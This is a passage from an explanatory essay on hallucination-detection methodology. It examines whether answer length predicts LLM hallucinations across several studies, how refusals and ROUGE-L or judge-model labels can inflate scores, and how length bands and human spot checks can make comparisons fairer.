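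In its main text, the paper calls length a contributing cause of hallucination, but in an appendix it argues that length is a consequence of the model's reasoning and not a direct cause. The same experiment changed the instruction, so it shows that asking for longer answers lowered accuracy on the fact in question, but it cannot show whether the extra words themselves caused the errors.

Different models are a less likely explanation for the disagreement, because both studies included the same version of Mistral 7B. Their other models did differ, though, and Santilli and colleagues gave their models the passages for SQuAD, which makes wrong answers there less likely to come from missing knowledge.

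Refusals may inflate some of the results for Llama, because Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations rather than abstentions. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", so a length baseline gets credit for detecting it. With sample answers in the prompt, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's supposed hallucinations on Natural Questions and SQuAD. But they made up only about 1% for Mistral on TriviaQA, where length had its highest AUROC, 0.73, so they can't explain why length worked for Mistral. Santilli and colleagues' labels had no separate category for refusals either.

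A direct test would give both prompts to the same models, use the same judge and leave out refusals. Neither study did this. Existing evidence suggests length is a moderately useful warning sign when a model has been told to be brief, and much less useful when the prompt fixes the form of the answer.

### When length does carry information

Length can also predict errors simply because longer answers contain more claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 10% of answers with 5 claims contain a false one, compared with 64% of answers with 50. In a test with equal numbers of 5-claim and 50-claim answers, where one false claim makes an answer "wrong", predicting wrong answers from length alone gives an AUROC of 0.79. The labels are correct and length does predict them, but it can't be used to identify which claims are false.

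Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, report a similar figure for descriptions of chest X-rays. They gave 856 images to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three prompts for each image: describe all the findings, say whether a particular finding is present, or suggest possible diagnoses. An answer counted as hallucinated if it mentioned a finding that wasn't there or omitted one that was, so the term covers more than false statements. Hallucinated answers averaged 1,297 characters and the others 402. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.78, which varied with the question:

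| Prompt | AUROC of length |
|---|---|
| Suggest possible diagnoses | 0.79 |
| Describe all findings | 0.65 |
| Is this finding present? | 0.45 |
| All three combined | 0.78 |

On the narrow yes-or-no questions, answer length detected hallucinations slightly worse than chance. The combined figure is much higher because the harder prompts also get longer answers. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 339 characters on the narrow questions and hallucinated in 30% of its answers, while on diagnoses it averaged 2,752 characters and hallucinated in 97%. A long answer therefore usually means a harder question, which is already clear from the prompt.

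The 0.79 for diagnoses may have a similar cause. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, matches the image to a fixed list of findings instead of writing text, so its answers averaged 128 characters, while every other model's averaged at least 1,399. It also had the lowest hallucination rate on this prompt, 79% compared with 97% to 99% for the others, so it produced about two-thirds of the answers without a hallucination. If all of its answers were shorter than the other models' answers, and length didn't predict hallucination within either group, the difference between the groups would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.77.

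Wang and Li recommend flagging long answers for human review. This could work in a hospital system that handles all three kinds of question, because the long answers did contain more errors. But their results don't show that a long answer is riskier than a short one from the same model to the same kind of question. They report AUROCs for each model and for each kind of question, but not for each model on each kind of question.

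Janiak and colleagues also cite HaluEval, a set of texts with known hallucinations, as evidence that hallucinated text is longer in summaries and conversations. HaluEval is weak evidence because its creators instructed a model to write false answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that such answers are unusually easy to recognise. A detector they trained had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two sets of natural hallucinations. Extra length may be one of the traits that make the deliberately written hallucinations easier to detect.

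### Making the tests fairer

The easiest safeguard is to report how well length alone detects hallucinations on the same answers and labels. A detector that needs ten extra answers per question should clearly beat a word count. If length scores very highly, as it did for Mistral with ROUGE-L labels, either the labels penalize long answers or long answers really are wrong more often. Checking a sample by hand can show which is true.

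Researchers can also compare answers of similar length by sorting them into bands, such as 1 to 5 words and 6 to 15 words, and calculating the AUROC within each band. The AUROC of a detector that relies on length should then fall towards 0.5. In the invented quiz example, the ROUGE-L labels give detector A an AUROC of 0.5 among the three short replies. The AUROC cannot be calculated among the three long ones because ROUGE-L labelled them all incorrect, although two were correct. A band in which every answer has the same label is therefore worth checking for labelling errors.

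Splitting results by length can also change which detector looks best. Chen and colleagues split results by document length, not answer length, on their benchmark TRIVIA+, in which models answer questions using documents of up to 94,000 characters. For documents under 1,000 characters, a version of SelfCheckGPT had an F1 of 0.74 and a judge model had 0.71. For documents over 5,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT fell to 0.51 and the judge only to 0.62. A single average would hide most of this difference. F1 also depends on the share of hallucinated answers, which may vary between length bands, so AUROC would make the comparison cleaner.

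Judge models are better labellers than ROUGE-L, but they can also inflate detectors' scores. Chen and colleagues compared labels from a language model with labels from people. One detector prompted a language model with almost the same instructions as the labeller, plus three examples. Its F1 was 0.93 on the model's labels and 0.69 on the human ones. SelfCheckGPT had a smaller gap, with 0.76 on the model's labels and 0.68 on the human ones. The first detector did so well on the model's labels mainly because it made the same judgements as the labeller, including the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same risk when one model serves as both the judge and part of the detector.

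Human labels avoid that particular overlap, but people make mistakes too. On TRIVIA+, trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the long documents, and collected up to six judgements per sentence to compensate. If people miss more errors in long texts, even human labels could favour some detectors over others.

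Labelling thousands of answers this carefully is expensive. A practical compromise is to use a judge model for the full test and have several people check a random sample from each length band. The sample should include ordinary answers as well as those on which two methods disagree, and it should be large enough to compare how often the judge rejects correct answers and accepts false ones in each band. If those rates are similar for short and long answers, the judge's mistakes are unlikely to raise a detector's score for measuring length.
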